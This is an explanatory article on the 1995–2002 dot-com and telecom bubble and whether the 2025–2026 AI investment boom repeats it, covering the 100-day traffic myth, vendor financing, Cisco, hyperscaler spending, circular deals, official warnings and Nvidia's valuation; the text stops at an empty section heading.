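# The dot-com bubble as a precedent for the AI investment boom

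## What happened in the internet bubble of 1995 to 2002

The dot-com bubble was a boom and crash in technology shares and telecom networks, centered on the United States. Between 1995 and early 2000, investors bid up the shares of internet companies, while telephone and data carriers borrowed heavily to build networks for the traffic they expected. Most of that value disappeared between 2000 and 2002. People compare AI with this episode because AI has drawn investment on an even larger scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. AI shares then fell in what Tiarsmith's *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company* (2026) called the biggest tech selloff in years.

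A bubble is a rise in prices or investment well beyond what later profits can justify, followed by a collapse. A bubble can therefore form around a technology that works, and nobody can be certain that a boom is a bubble until the profits have arrived or failed to arrive.

Two booms collapsed together in 2000. One was in the shares of internet companies, many of them young and unprofitable. The other was in telecom, where carriers spent hundreds of billions of dollars on cable, switches and wireless networks. Investors in both believed the internet was growing extraordinarily fast, but the telecom boom relied far more on debt and did more lasting damage.

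### The stock boom

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange where most technology companies listed, rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to a close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, nearly seven times as high. It gained 85.6% in 1999 alone. More American stocks fell than rose that year, because investors were selling slower-growing companies to buy internet shares.

Profits did not keep up with share prices. The Nasdaq's price-earnings ratio, which is share price divided by yearly profit per share, reached about 200 in late 1999. Profits would have had to grow tenfold, with share prices unchanged, to bring the ratio down to a more ordinary 20.

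The Nasdaq reached its low in October 2002, about 78% below its March 2000 peak. To recover, it had to rise to about four and a half times that low, and it did not close above the peak until April 2015, 15 years after the record was set.

Pets.com and Webvan are the usual examples of what investors were buying. Pets.com sold pet food and supplies online, often below cost, and paid to ship the heavy bags. It advertised heavily, on the theory that the first company to build a large customer base could charge profitable prices later. It raised about $82 million by selling shares to the public in February 2000 and closed that November. Webvan delivered groceries from large automated warehouses that it built before it had enough orders to fill them. It raised $375 million by going public in November 1999, and investors valued it at about $8 billion on the first day of trading. In 2000 it lost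 more than $400 million on sales of under $200 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in July 2001.

Both companies relied on investors to cover their losses, which worked as long as share prices rose. In March 2000 the financial weekly Barron's published a cover article warning that internet companies were running out of cash. Once prices were falling, a company with only a few months' money left could no longer raise enough to survive by selling new shares. By November most internet stocks had dropped 75% from their highs, a loss of about $1.76 trillion.

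### The telecom boom

The telecom boom began with deregulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the regional Bell companies, which held local telephone monopolies, to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Regulators had also released more radio spectrum in 1995, and *The Telecommunications Crash* (Litan 2002) recounts that customers in most markets soon had five or six wireless carriers to choose from instead of two. New local carriers alone spent over $60 billion between 1996 and 2001. The industry as a whole spent more than $500 billion on fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks in the five years after the act, most of it borrowed.

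Telecom carriers laid fiber ahead of demand and built the long routes first. Fiber under a city street earns nothing until it is connected to a paying customer, and those connections were expensive too. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) described carriers that had paid $1 million a mile or more for their networks and then ran out of money before they could connect the buildings alongside. Crews had torn up the asphalt outside one Seattle salon 28 times since 1990, and the salon still had no fiber connection.

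Falling prices then pushed carriers into financial trouble. A network is expensive to build, but carrying extra traffic on it costs almost nothing, so competing carriers with empty cables and interest to pay will accept nearly any price for that traffic. The Richmond Fed described long-haul carriers that slashed prices and spent more on sales, gained volume, and still could not cover their operating costs and debts. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. At that rate, bandwidth that originally cost a dollar would cost about 12 cents two years later. One phone company told the Deseret News in 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million.

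The carriers owed as much as before but had less revenue to repay it. 360networks, Global Crossing, XO Communications and most of the new local carriers went bankrupt. WorldCom followed in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its managers had hidden the slump by recording operating costs as capital spending, which spread those costs over many years and inflated current profits. By that autumn, the known accounting irregularities exceeded $7.4 billion.

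The usual figures do not settle how much of the fiber was surplus. Litan wrote in December 2002 that no more than 2% of North America's added long-distance capacity was in use. The research firm TeleGeography, which Dreazen cited, put the share of installed fiber in use at 2.7%, and The Seattle Times gave an estimate that 95% of the cable was dark fiber, meaning cable that carries no traffic. Light Reading reported that the manufacturers Corning and OFS objected to this way of counting and argued that the supply of lit fiber (cable with working equipment at each end) was much more in balance with demand. The dark share does overstate the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and a carrier that has dug one may sensibly lay many spare strands. But prices fell by nearly nine-tenths in two years, which would not happen in a market close to balance, so the price record is better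 evidence that the glut was real.

People also disagreed about who had caused the telecom bust. The Bell companies blamed regulators for setting lease rates so low that far too many competitors entered the market, according to Litan, while the competitors blamed the Bells for fighting the new rules in court for years. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argued that the episode makes sense only in light of the regulatory and technological changes of the time, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate.

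### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The most influential of those forecasts can be traced to a 1997 white paper from Inktomi, an internet software company. The paper quoted Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that was one of the largest operators of internet backbone networks. O'Dell estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days and expected demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future.

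In April 1998, within about a year of UUNet's estimate that demand for its own service was doubling every 100 days, the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry et al.). The report's chapter on building out the internet attributed the figure to UUNet, but its introduction stated it as fact, with the source in an endnote. The Associated Press then reported that traffic was growing at that rate, "the government said".

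Executives kept repeating the claim, or a similar one that usage was doubling every three months. In 2000, James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, cited such growth to financial analysts as proof that the supply of American fiber could not meet demand. In September of that year, UUNet's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

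Andrew Odlyzko, a researcher at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman had already published a correction in October 1998. Their paper, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998), put traffic growth at about 100% a year, meaning that traffic doubled annually. A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by 2 to the power 3.65, or about 12.6, each year. Over four years, traffic would grow roughly 25,000-fold at that rate, compared with 16-fold if it doubled annually.

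*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates the traffic on American backbones each December, in terabytes a month. The right-hand column below shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the paper's 1996 figure.

| December | Estimate by Coffman and Odlyzko | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
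| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The estimates have wide ranges because most internet providers did not publish their traffic, and Coffman and Odlyzko counted anything from 70% to 150% a year as "doubling". Errors of that size are too small to make the claim that traffic doubled every three months true. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, half a billion users would each have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

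The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online and traffic rose about ninetyfold over the two years. By 1997 growth had fallen back to a doubling each year, so the claim was out of date by about the time Inktomi printed it.

Confusion between traffic and capacity helped keep the figure in circulation. WorldCom officials told Dreazen that it had referred to the capacity of the company's network and denied any intent to mislead. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, found that WorldCom's claims from 1998 to 2000 did seem to be about capacity. At the end of 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of capacity in use would fall by three quarters each year, leading to a glut.

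New capacity did not always fill as soon as it opened, though many people in the industry assumed it would. JANET, Britain's academic network, doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998 and announced brisk use of the new line, but Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

Many engineers at the large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false but did not say so in public, according to Odlyzko's summary of the replies to that 2010 message. Some felt bound by loyalty to a small profession. Others found the myth useful in internal budget fights, since expansion plans get little scrutiny when demand is exploding. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that researchers in the same company had measured a doubling. When Odlyzko corrected the unit's staff at the end of 2000,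 many seemed disappointed, even though the lower figure meant that AT&T was gaining market share.

The false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days does not fully explain the overbuilding. Kevin Werbach, a former telecom regulator, told Dreazen that nobody had forced the carriers to build so many redundant networks. More than a dozen companies built them, each hoping to win a large share of the same traffic. Cheap credit and deregulation would probably have produced some overbuilding at any plausible growth rate, but the 100-day claim gave lenders and shareholders a reason to think that overbuilding was impossible.

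### Vendor financing

Equipment makers profited from the construction and also financed some of it. In vendor financing, a supplier lends its customers the money to buy its products. Suppose a supplier spends $60 making a switch and lends a carrier $100 to buy it. The supplier books a $100 sale and a $40 profit and records the loan as an asset, although no cash has come in from outside. If the carrier repays the loan, the supplier keeps the $40 profit. If the carrier goes bankrupt and repays nothing, the supplier must write off the $100 loan, which cancels the profit and leaves a $60 loss, the cost of making the switch.

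Lending to customers is ordinary business when the borrowers are sound. In the late 1990s, many were new carriers with little revenue, and the loans raised the sales figures that investors were watching, which made demand look stronger than it was. In 2000, Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996, had about $8.1 billion of customer financing commitments, and its Canadian rival Nortel had about $3.1 billion. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless carrier for businesses, which filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. That fiscal year, Lucent recorded charges of more than $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans. Nortel reported a loss of $27.3 billion for 2001, but most of it came from writing down companies it had bought at boom prices, and customer loans accounted for a much smaller part.

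A supplier that sells for cash loses only future orders when its customers fail. Lucent had sold on credit, so it also lost the money it was owed for equipment it had already delivered.

### Cisco

Cisco was in a stronger position than either, but its shareholders still did badly. It made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, and it was profitable. Its shares rose roughly 4,000% from the end of 1994 to March 2000. On March 27, 2000, more than two weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, its market value reached $555.5 billion and passed Microsoft's $541.6 billion, briefly making it the world's most valuable company. Tiarsmith puts its price-earnings ratio at the peak above 200, which implies a yearly profit of less than $2.8 billion.

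Cisco had stocked up on parts because its managers expected orders to keep growing. When carriers and dot-coms stopped buying, it was left with parts it could not sell, and in the spring of 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory. Its shares fell 87% from their peak. Cisco survived and eventually grew well beyond its size in 2000, but its shares did not close above their old high of $80.06 until December 2025, more than 25 years later. Investors who bought at that high were right about the business, but they had paid for more growth than it went on to deliver.

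### The recession and the telecom slump

The wider US economy went through a mild recession from March to November 2001, and the September 11 attacks took place during it. Output fell by less than 1%. Unemployment rose from a little over 4% to 5.5% by the end of the recession and kept rising until mid-2003, when it passed 6%.

The downturn was far deeper in telecom. By Litan's figures, half a million telecom workers had lost their jobs by late 2002, and shareholders had lost roughly $2 trillion. Worldwide, Noam (2006) counted more than $1 trillion of accumulated debt and a $4 trillion decline in stock values. Network companies cut their capital spending in half, which pulled equipment makers into the slump, and research and development fell sharply. The industry did not stabilize until 2004.

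## The case that AI is repeating the bubble

Skeptics argue that the AI boom repeats both halves of the 2000 collapse, with startups losing money on their customers, as the dot-coms did, and companies building expensive infrastructure ahead of proven demand, as the telecom carriers did. Some also argue that the technology does not work well enough to pay for itself. The financial argument does not depend on this technical one, which held up much less well in 2026.

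### Ed Zitron's argument

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is the most prolific of these skeptics. He first made the case in March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. In January 2026 he published *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*, followed by a four-part podcast version, *AI Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*. He was answering people who call AI "just like the dot-com bubble" to reassure others, since the internet turned out well.

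Zitron argues that the reckless companies in 2000 were startups and indebted carriers, while established firms such as Microsoft stayed sensible. Now the established firms are the big spenders. Microsoft's property and equipment grew from about $88 billion at the start of 2023 to $230 billion by late 2025. Depreciation delays the effect of this spending on profits by spreading an asset's cost over the years it is expected to be useful. A company that pays $60 billion for chips with a six-year life reports a $10 billion cost in each of those years, whether or not anyone rents the chips.

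Zitron also thinks the boom depends too heavily on one supplier, Nvidia, which sells most of the GPUs (the chips that run most AI models). In January Nvidia made up about 7% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In 2000 Cisco's share was 3.1%, Nortel's 1.4% and Lucent's 0.88%, by his figures. Four customers accounted for 61% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2025, while AT&T and Verizon together accounted for 23% of Lucent's in 2000. A few companies could therefore end the boom by changing their budgets.

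Zitron's most interesting argument is that AI companies, unlike dot-com companies, cannot wait for a wave of new users. Only about 52% of Americans were online in 2000, mostly over slow connections, so struggling internet companies could hope to gain customers as the network improved. Almost anyone with a connection can already use a chatbot for free, so Zitron concludes that weak sales must be due to weak products. This argument works better for chatbots than for AI agents, which need far more computing power per user. Zitron takes the usage limits at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a sign that the company cannot afford to serve its customers, but a shortage of chips would lead to the same limits.

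Zitron compares the industry's talk of insatiable demand for computing to the old claim that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days. Coffman and Odlyzko could check that claim against traffic records, but outsiders cannot check the AI claim in the same way because Microsoft and the other hyperscalers (the largest operators of data centers) publish little about their AI revenue. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show that demand is low.

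### Which of the forecasts failed

Zitron's forecasts have a poor record where they can be checked. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the companies' accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In the first half of 2026, revenue rose by 30% at Meta, 23% at Google's parent Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft.

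In October 2026, Zitron repeated in *AI Had Better Work Out* an earlier line that the industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make "single-digit billions". If he meant revenue, the claim conflicts with his own *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on December 1, which puts Microsoft's AI revenue alone at about $34 billion for the year to June.

In January Zitron also predicted that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would run out of money within a year. With less than two months left, OpenAI is still paying its bills, including about $10 billion to Microsoft in the latest reported quarter. Two of his forecasts about Nvidia are still unresolved. He thought investors' expectations implied yearly revenue of $500 billion to $600 billion by 2028, and said Nvidia could not reach it. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter at the time was $57 billion, equivalent to $228 billion a year.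 He also expects Nvidia to lose 40% to 90% of its revenue when the boom ends, but gave no date. He wrote in *Bursting Bubbles* on November 20 that the bubble "is yet to burst".

Zitron's forecasts about AI capability were his least accurate. In January he told listeners that transformers, the type of model behind the leading chatbots, were inherently limited. In August, in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, he granted that they were useful for small pieces of work and guessed that in a year they would do "the same thing". Models improved rapidly during 2026 and showed no sign of such a limit. By November he agreed that they had become a dangerous tool for ordinary cybercriminals, though he still thought their abilities and financial returns were overstated.

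### Gary Marcus and the price of similar products

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a technical argument and a financial one. The technical argument is that language models learn statistical patterns in text without forming a reliable model of the world, so larger models and more data will not cure their errors. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, suggested that progress would stall, and it has not. A narrower claim, that models make mistakes a competent person would not, is still true, and it matters commercially because customers have to pay someone to check the work.

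Marcus's financial argument is that sellers of similar models cannot keep prices high. If several companies can build nearly the same model within months of one another, customers will move to the cheapest. Competition then pushes the price toward the cost of running the model, which leaves little to repay what the companies spent on training and data centers. This could happen even if the models were excellent, just as the fiber carriers went bankrupt even though their cable worked.

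AI companies could escape this if one of them kept a lasting lead, if customers found it hard to switch, or if computing power stayed scarce. Lower prices could also increase use enough to raise total revenue. Zitron argues, as a criticism, that customers' bills are rising even though the price of each unit of text has fallen, because customers use so many more units. Higher bills benefit the sellers, but whether they are enough depends on revenue and costs, which the next section covers.

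### The scale of the building

In October 2025, AI still looked like a smaller boom than the dot-com one. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters (via Carrier Management) that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022. Dot-com investment rose by 1.2% of GDP between 1995 and 2000.

That comparison is now out of date. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. The extra $330 billion is about 1% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, so one year's planned increase at four companies nearly equals the five-year rise of the late 1990s.

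The two measures do not match exactly, because the four companies also build abroad and some of their spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI. If only half of the increase were AI investment in the United States, the IMF's figure would rise to around 0.9%, without counting Oracle and the smaller data center firms. Relative to the economy, the AI boom is probably now about as large as the dot-com boom was.

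Venture capital has grown even faster. Zitron puts venture investment at $338.3 billion in 2025, compared with an inflation-adjusted $344.5 billion in the United States over the four years from 1997 to 2000. AI companies received about $168 billion of the 2025 money, about half the dot-com total.

### From cash to debt

Hyperscalers paid for the early part of the boom mostly with their own cash, but that has become harder. The table compares their 2026 spending plans, as reported by Fortune, with Luu's figures for their operating profits, in billions of dollars.

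| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Operating profit, first half of 2026 | Profit at that rate for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | up to 205 | 80 | 160 |
| Microsoft | about 170 | 79 | 158 |
| Meta | up to 145 | 42 | 84 |

All three plan to spend more than they are earning, and Amazon's plan is even larger, at about $220 billion. Operating profit is only a rough guide to the money available, because it leaves out tax and subtracts depreciation, which uses no cash. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates less its capital spending, is a better measure. The Next Web reported in October that the spending had pushed Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow below zero. According to Zitron, Oracle's turned negative earlier, reaching minus $13 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

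A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow. Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% in 2024, according to Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

Unlike bonds, many of a company's other financial commitments do not appear on its balance sheet. Zitron cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that the large AI companies have more than $3 trillion of such commitments. About $1 trillion is for leases that have not started. Roughly $2 trillion is for guarantees on the value of leased property and for take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay even if it no longer wants what it ordered. Alphabet alone has about $924 billion of purchase commitments, $213.4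 billion of which it must pay within 12 months.

Zitron adds the Fed's figure to $895 billion of commitments by Anthropic and $718 billion that OpenAI has promised to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and arrives at more than $4.6 trillion. This total overstates what could be lost. Hyperscalers expect to use much of what the AI developers owe to pay their own builders and suppliers, so the total counts that money twice. It does show how many companies depend on OpenAI and Anthropic being able to pay.

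The weakest borrowers are further down that chain. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, rent out GPUs in data centers. They carry more debt than hyperscalers and earn less. Other contractors build data centers and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler leaves early, the contractor is left with an empty building and the loan that paid for it. Private lenders hold a growing part of this debt. Direct lending funds, which lend to companies without going through banks, quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

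### How a circular deal works

In a circular deal, a company invests in or lends to a firm that commits to buying the company's chips or computing services. The best-known one is between Microsoft and OpenAI. By late 2025 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI in return for a stake, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

Microsoft buys chips and builds data centers to supply OpenAI with computing power. OpenAI pays as it uses the machines, and Microsoft records the payments as revenue. They came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to the figures Zitron gives. The growth in this revenue helps justify Microsoft's next round of building. With more computing power, OpenAI can develop better models and raise more money from investors, some of which also goes to Microsoft.

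Much of the cash OpenAI paid Microsoft must have come from customers and other investors, because the payments in that one year were nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to invest in all the years before. But Microsoft would lose in several ways at once if OpenAI ran short of money. Its stake would lose value, the revenue it expected from OpenAI would disappear, and it would have to find new tenants for data centers it had built for OpenAI. Lucent was similarly exposed to Winstar, as both its lender and its supplier.

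The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investment loses value just when the revenue tied to it dries up. Its staff reviewed 14 publicly disclosed circular deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reported in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that AI firms in these deals raised roughly $950 billion ($300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt) and promised their backers $1.4 trillion of future revenue. The firms therefore received 68 cents of financing for every dollar of revenue they promised. They owe about $320 billion of the debt themselves, according to Stan, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and most of the promised revenue.

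### Official warnings

The IMF became more concerned about an AI bust over the course of a year. In October 2025 Gourinchas thought a dot-com-style bust was possible but unlikely to damage the wider financial system, because "this is not financed by debt". The Bank of England and the European Central Bank also warned that autumn that AI shares could fall sharply, and in December the Bank of England said that growing AI debt could pass losses on to lenders. In April 2026 the IMF noted that some AI firms relied increasingly on circular financing, but judged the effect on financial stability "modest currently". By October 2026 it ranked an AI-driven market correction among the three key risks to global markets, one that would follow if AI investment or profits faltered.

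The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, made the most direct historical comparison. Its annual report of June 2026 placed AI beside the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, as Lichtenberg describes. In all three, investment exceeded what the technology could earn and then fell, and a recession followed. These cases cannot show how often investment booms end badly, because all three were chosen from booms that did. The BIS did not call AI a bubble, and it accepted that AI saves people 20% to 50% of their time on the tasks researchers have studied.

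BIS economists also modeled the boom as a contest in which each company spends heavily because it expects only a few winners. Each company's bid may make sense on its own, but together the companies can spend more than the whole market is worth, as the fiber carriers did. In the model's adverse scenarios, the sector as a whole loses money.

A fall in share prices would also reach more households than it did in 2000. Shares made up 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25.9% at the end of 2000, according to Federal Reserve data that Zitron cites.

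### Do profitable funders make a difference?

The usual objection to the comparison is that AI's main funders are profitable and the telecom carriers were not. Zitron agrees that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon are very profitable, but argues that other GPU buyers are unprofitable and will fail when they can no longer borrow.

The reply still holds for the four largest companies. Microsoft's capital spending in the year to June 2026 was about $115 billion, and its operating profit in 2025 was $143 billion. If it wrote off that entire year's spending, its profit would still cover the loss. No carrier that went bankrupt after 2000 could have absorbed such a loss. Borrowing has weakened this protection but not removed it, because the four companies' older businesses, such as advertising and office software, would still earn money if AI disappointed.

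The reply is much weaker for everyone who depends on those four. Neoclouds, building contractors and their lenders have no large older business to fall back on, and Oracle has taken on $248 billion of lease obligations, mainly to serve OpenAI. Microsoft's profits would not repay a loan to one of these firms. Zhang Tao, the BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, warned that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the financing comes through hedge funds and private credit.

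Profitable companies can also stop building whenever they choose. Telecom companies halved their capital spending after 2000. If the four hyperscalers cut theirs to half of what they plan for 2026, spending would fall by about $370 billion a year, or more than 1% of US GDP, and their free cash flow would improve at once. Most of the immediate loss would fall on Nvidia, construction firms and the other companies that had expanded to supply them.

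## The case that profits and demand make AI different

People who reject the comparison with 2000 usually start with company profits. In October 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told reporters that today's highly valued technology companies "actually have earnings". *Why We Are Not in a Bubble... Yet*, a paper published that month by Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at the bank Goldman Sachs, argued that profits rather than speculation explained the rise in share prices. Three weeks after Powell spoke, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to talk of a bubble by saying, "From our vantage point, we see something very different." Nvidia announced the same day that cloud providers had sold out of its GPUs.

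Those who see AI as different argue that the leading companies earn large profits, that their shares are cheaper relative to profits than market leaders' shares were in 2000, and that customers use new computing capacity as soon as it opens. Dot-com-era telecom carriers, by contrast, left more than nine-tenths of their fiber unused.

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, both about double the figures a year earlier. Two days after a sharp fall in share prices, Ed Yardeni (2026), an independent market analyst, restated the case in *US MARKETS CALL*: "Valuations are falling while earnings are soaring."

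### Valuations in 2000 and 2026

The S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio, which divides its price by the profits analysts expect over the next 12 months, was about 25 in March 2000. On November 5, 2026, it was 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The same profit forecasts give a ratio of about 19 at the index's autumn high of roughly 7,900.

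MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reports that analysts expect S&P 500 companies to earn $427.70 a share in 2027. The index stood at 7,297 on December 4, about 17 times that figure. Such forecasts have been 5.9% too high on average over the past 25 years. Correcting for that average error raises the ratio only to about 18, but the forecasts would be much further off if the AI boom ended.

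Shares look far more expensive on the Shiller ratio, which doesn't rely on forecasts. It divides share prices by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The ratio was near 39 in November, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), compared with about 44 at its peak around the start of 2000. Profits have grown so fast that the ten-year average is well below what companies earn now, so whether shares are cheap depends on whether recent profits will last.

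The largest companies also make up more of the market than they did in 2000. In its October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF estimated that the S&P 500 was overvalued by about 10 percentage points, less than during the dot-com bubble. But the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) accounted for 33% of the index, whereas the ten largest companies made up only about 27% in March 2000.

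Profit growth is spread more widely. Analysts expected fourth-quarter profits to rise 23.6% at the Magnificent Seven and 30.6% at the other 493 companies, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). But the 493 include Broadcom, Micron and other suppliers to AI data centers, so their faster expected growth is less reassuring than it looks.

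### Why a high price does not prove a bubble

Even the investors who paid the prices of 2000 may have been rational. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) that uncertainty about a company's growth rate makes its shares more valuable, even when the expected rate stays the same.

A simplified version uses the standard formula for a share whose dividend grows at a constant rate forever:

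price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth rate. If r is 10% and g is certain to be 6%, the ratio is 1/0.04, or 25. If g is instead equally likely to be 3% or 9%, average growth is still 6%, but the ratio is about 14 at 3% growth and 100 at 9%, for an average of about 57. Investors would pay more than twice as much for the company with uncertain growth because fast growth adds far more value than slow growth removes.

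With the same numbers, the price can crash even though nobody made a mistake. If investors learn that growth will be 3%, the ratio falls from 57 to 14, a loss of 75%, which is close to the 78% the Nasdaq lost after March 2000. The company with uncertain growth is also much more sensitive to interest rates. If the required return rises from 10% to 11%, it loses about 45% of its value, while the company with certain growth loses 20%.

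No company can grow at 9% forever, so Pástor and Veronesi's full model assumes that competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits. They calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's level on March 10, 2000. Enough uncertainty can justify almost any price, so it matters that they found the same amount could also explain how sharply the Nasdaq's shares moved from day to day.

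*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) gives another reason stock prices can fall even when a technology succeeds. While only a few companies use the technology, investors can limit their risk by owning shares in many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors can't avoid the risk this way, so they demand a higher return, which lowers prices.

A boom like this can still end as a bubble, since later profits may not justify the price. But a high valuation ratio alone is not enough to conclude that investors were irrational in 2000 or are irrational now.

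### Nvidia and Cisco

Nvidia sells the essential equipment for the AI boom, as Cisco did for the internet. The table compares Nvidia's latest quarter with Cisco's fiscal year to July 2000. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products.

| | Cisco, 2000 | Nvidia, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio | above 200 at the peak | about 24 at the October peak, 13 on November 20 |
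| Revenue growth over a year | 55% | 103% |
| Gross margin | 64% | 75% |
| Net profit as a share of revenue | 14% | 56% |
| Largest customers | none at 10% of sales | three at 14%, 11% and 11% of sales |

Nvidia is more profitable than Cisco was and far cheaper relative to its profit, but it depends on fewer buyers. The ratio of 24 is Nvidia's record market value of about $5.7 trillion divided by four times its profit in the quarter to July. *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* (South, 2026) is the source for the ratio of 13 and the customer shares.

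Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks these profits should not reassure investors. In *The Cardinal Sign of a Bubble* (2025), he argued that very profitable companies such as Cisco, Intel and Microsoft drove the market of 1999 and 2000, and that the trouble came from building far more than customers needed. Suppliers stay profitable only as long as their customers keep building.

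Cisco's accounts show that signs of trouble can appear late. In the quarter to October 2000, seven months after its shares peaked, sales were still 66% higher than a year earlier. In the quarter to April 2001, sales fell 30% from the previous quarter.

If Nvidia's revenue halved while its gross margin and operating expenses stayed the same, its operating profit would drop from $77.5 billion a quarter to about $34 billion. At the same share price, its price-earnings ratio would rise from 13 to about 30, making the stock look expensive. A low ratio can therefore mean that investors doubt the profits will continue.

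Accounting rules also raise total reported profits while companies keep building data centers. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $60 billion for chips that cost Nvidia $15 billion to make. Nvidia records a gross profit of $45 billion immediately, while the hyperscaler records $10 billion of depreciation a year for six years. If the chips earn nothing, the two companies together still report $35 billion of extra profit in the first year, but they lose $15 billion over the six years. Some of the recent growth in S&P 500 profits must come from this difference in timing, and the effect would reverse if the building stopped.

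Nvidia's newer customers are also less financially secure. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to other data center customers, including neoclouds and ordinary businesses, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. These customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data center revenue, up from about 31% a year earlier, so hyperscalers' profits now support a smaller share of its sales.

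Nvidia supports some of this demand itself. South reports that Nvidia has given guarantees of up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that will house its equipment for OpenAI. Nvidia earns that much in less than two quarters, so it could cover the guarantees more easily than Lucent absorbed its bad loans. But it would probably have to pay just as its orders were falling.

It has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. Its products cost about $29 billion to make in the latest quarter, so at that rate the supplies would last more than three years. Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory after making the same kind of bet on continued growth.

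### Revenue as a test of demand

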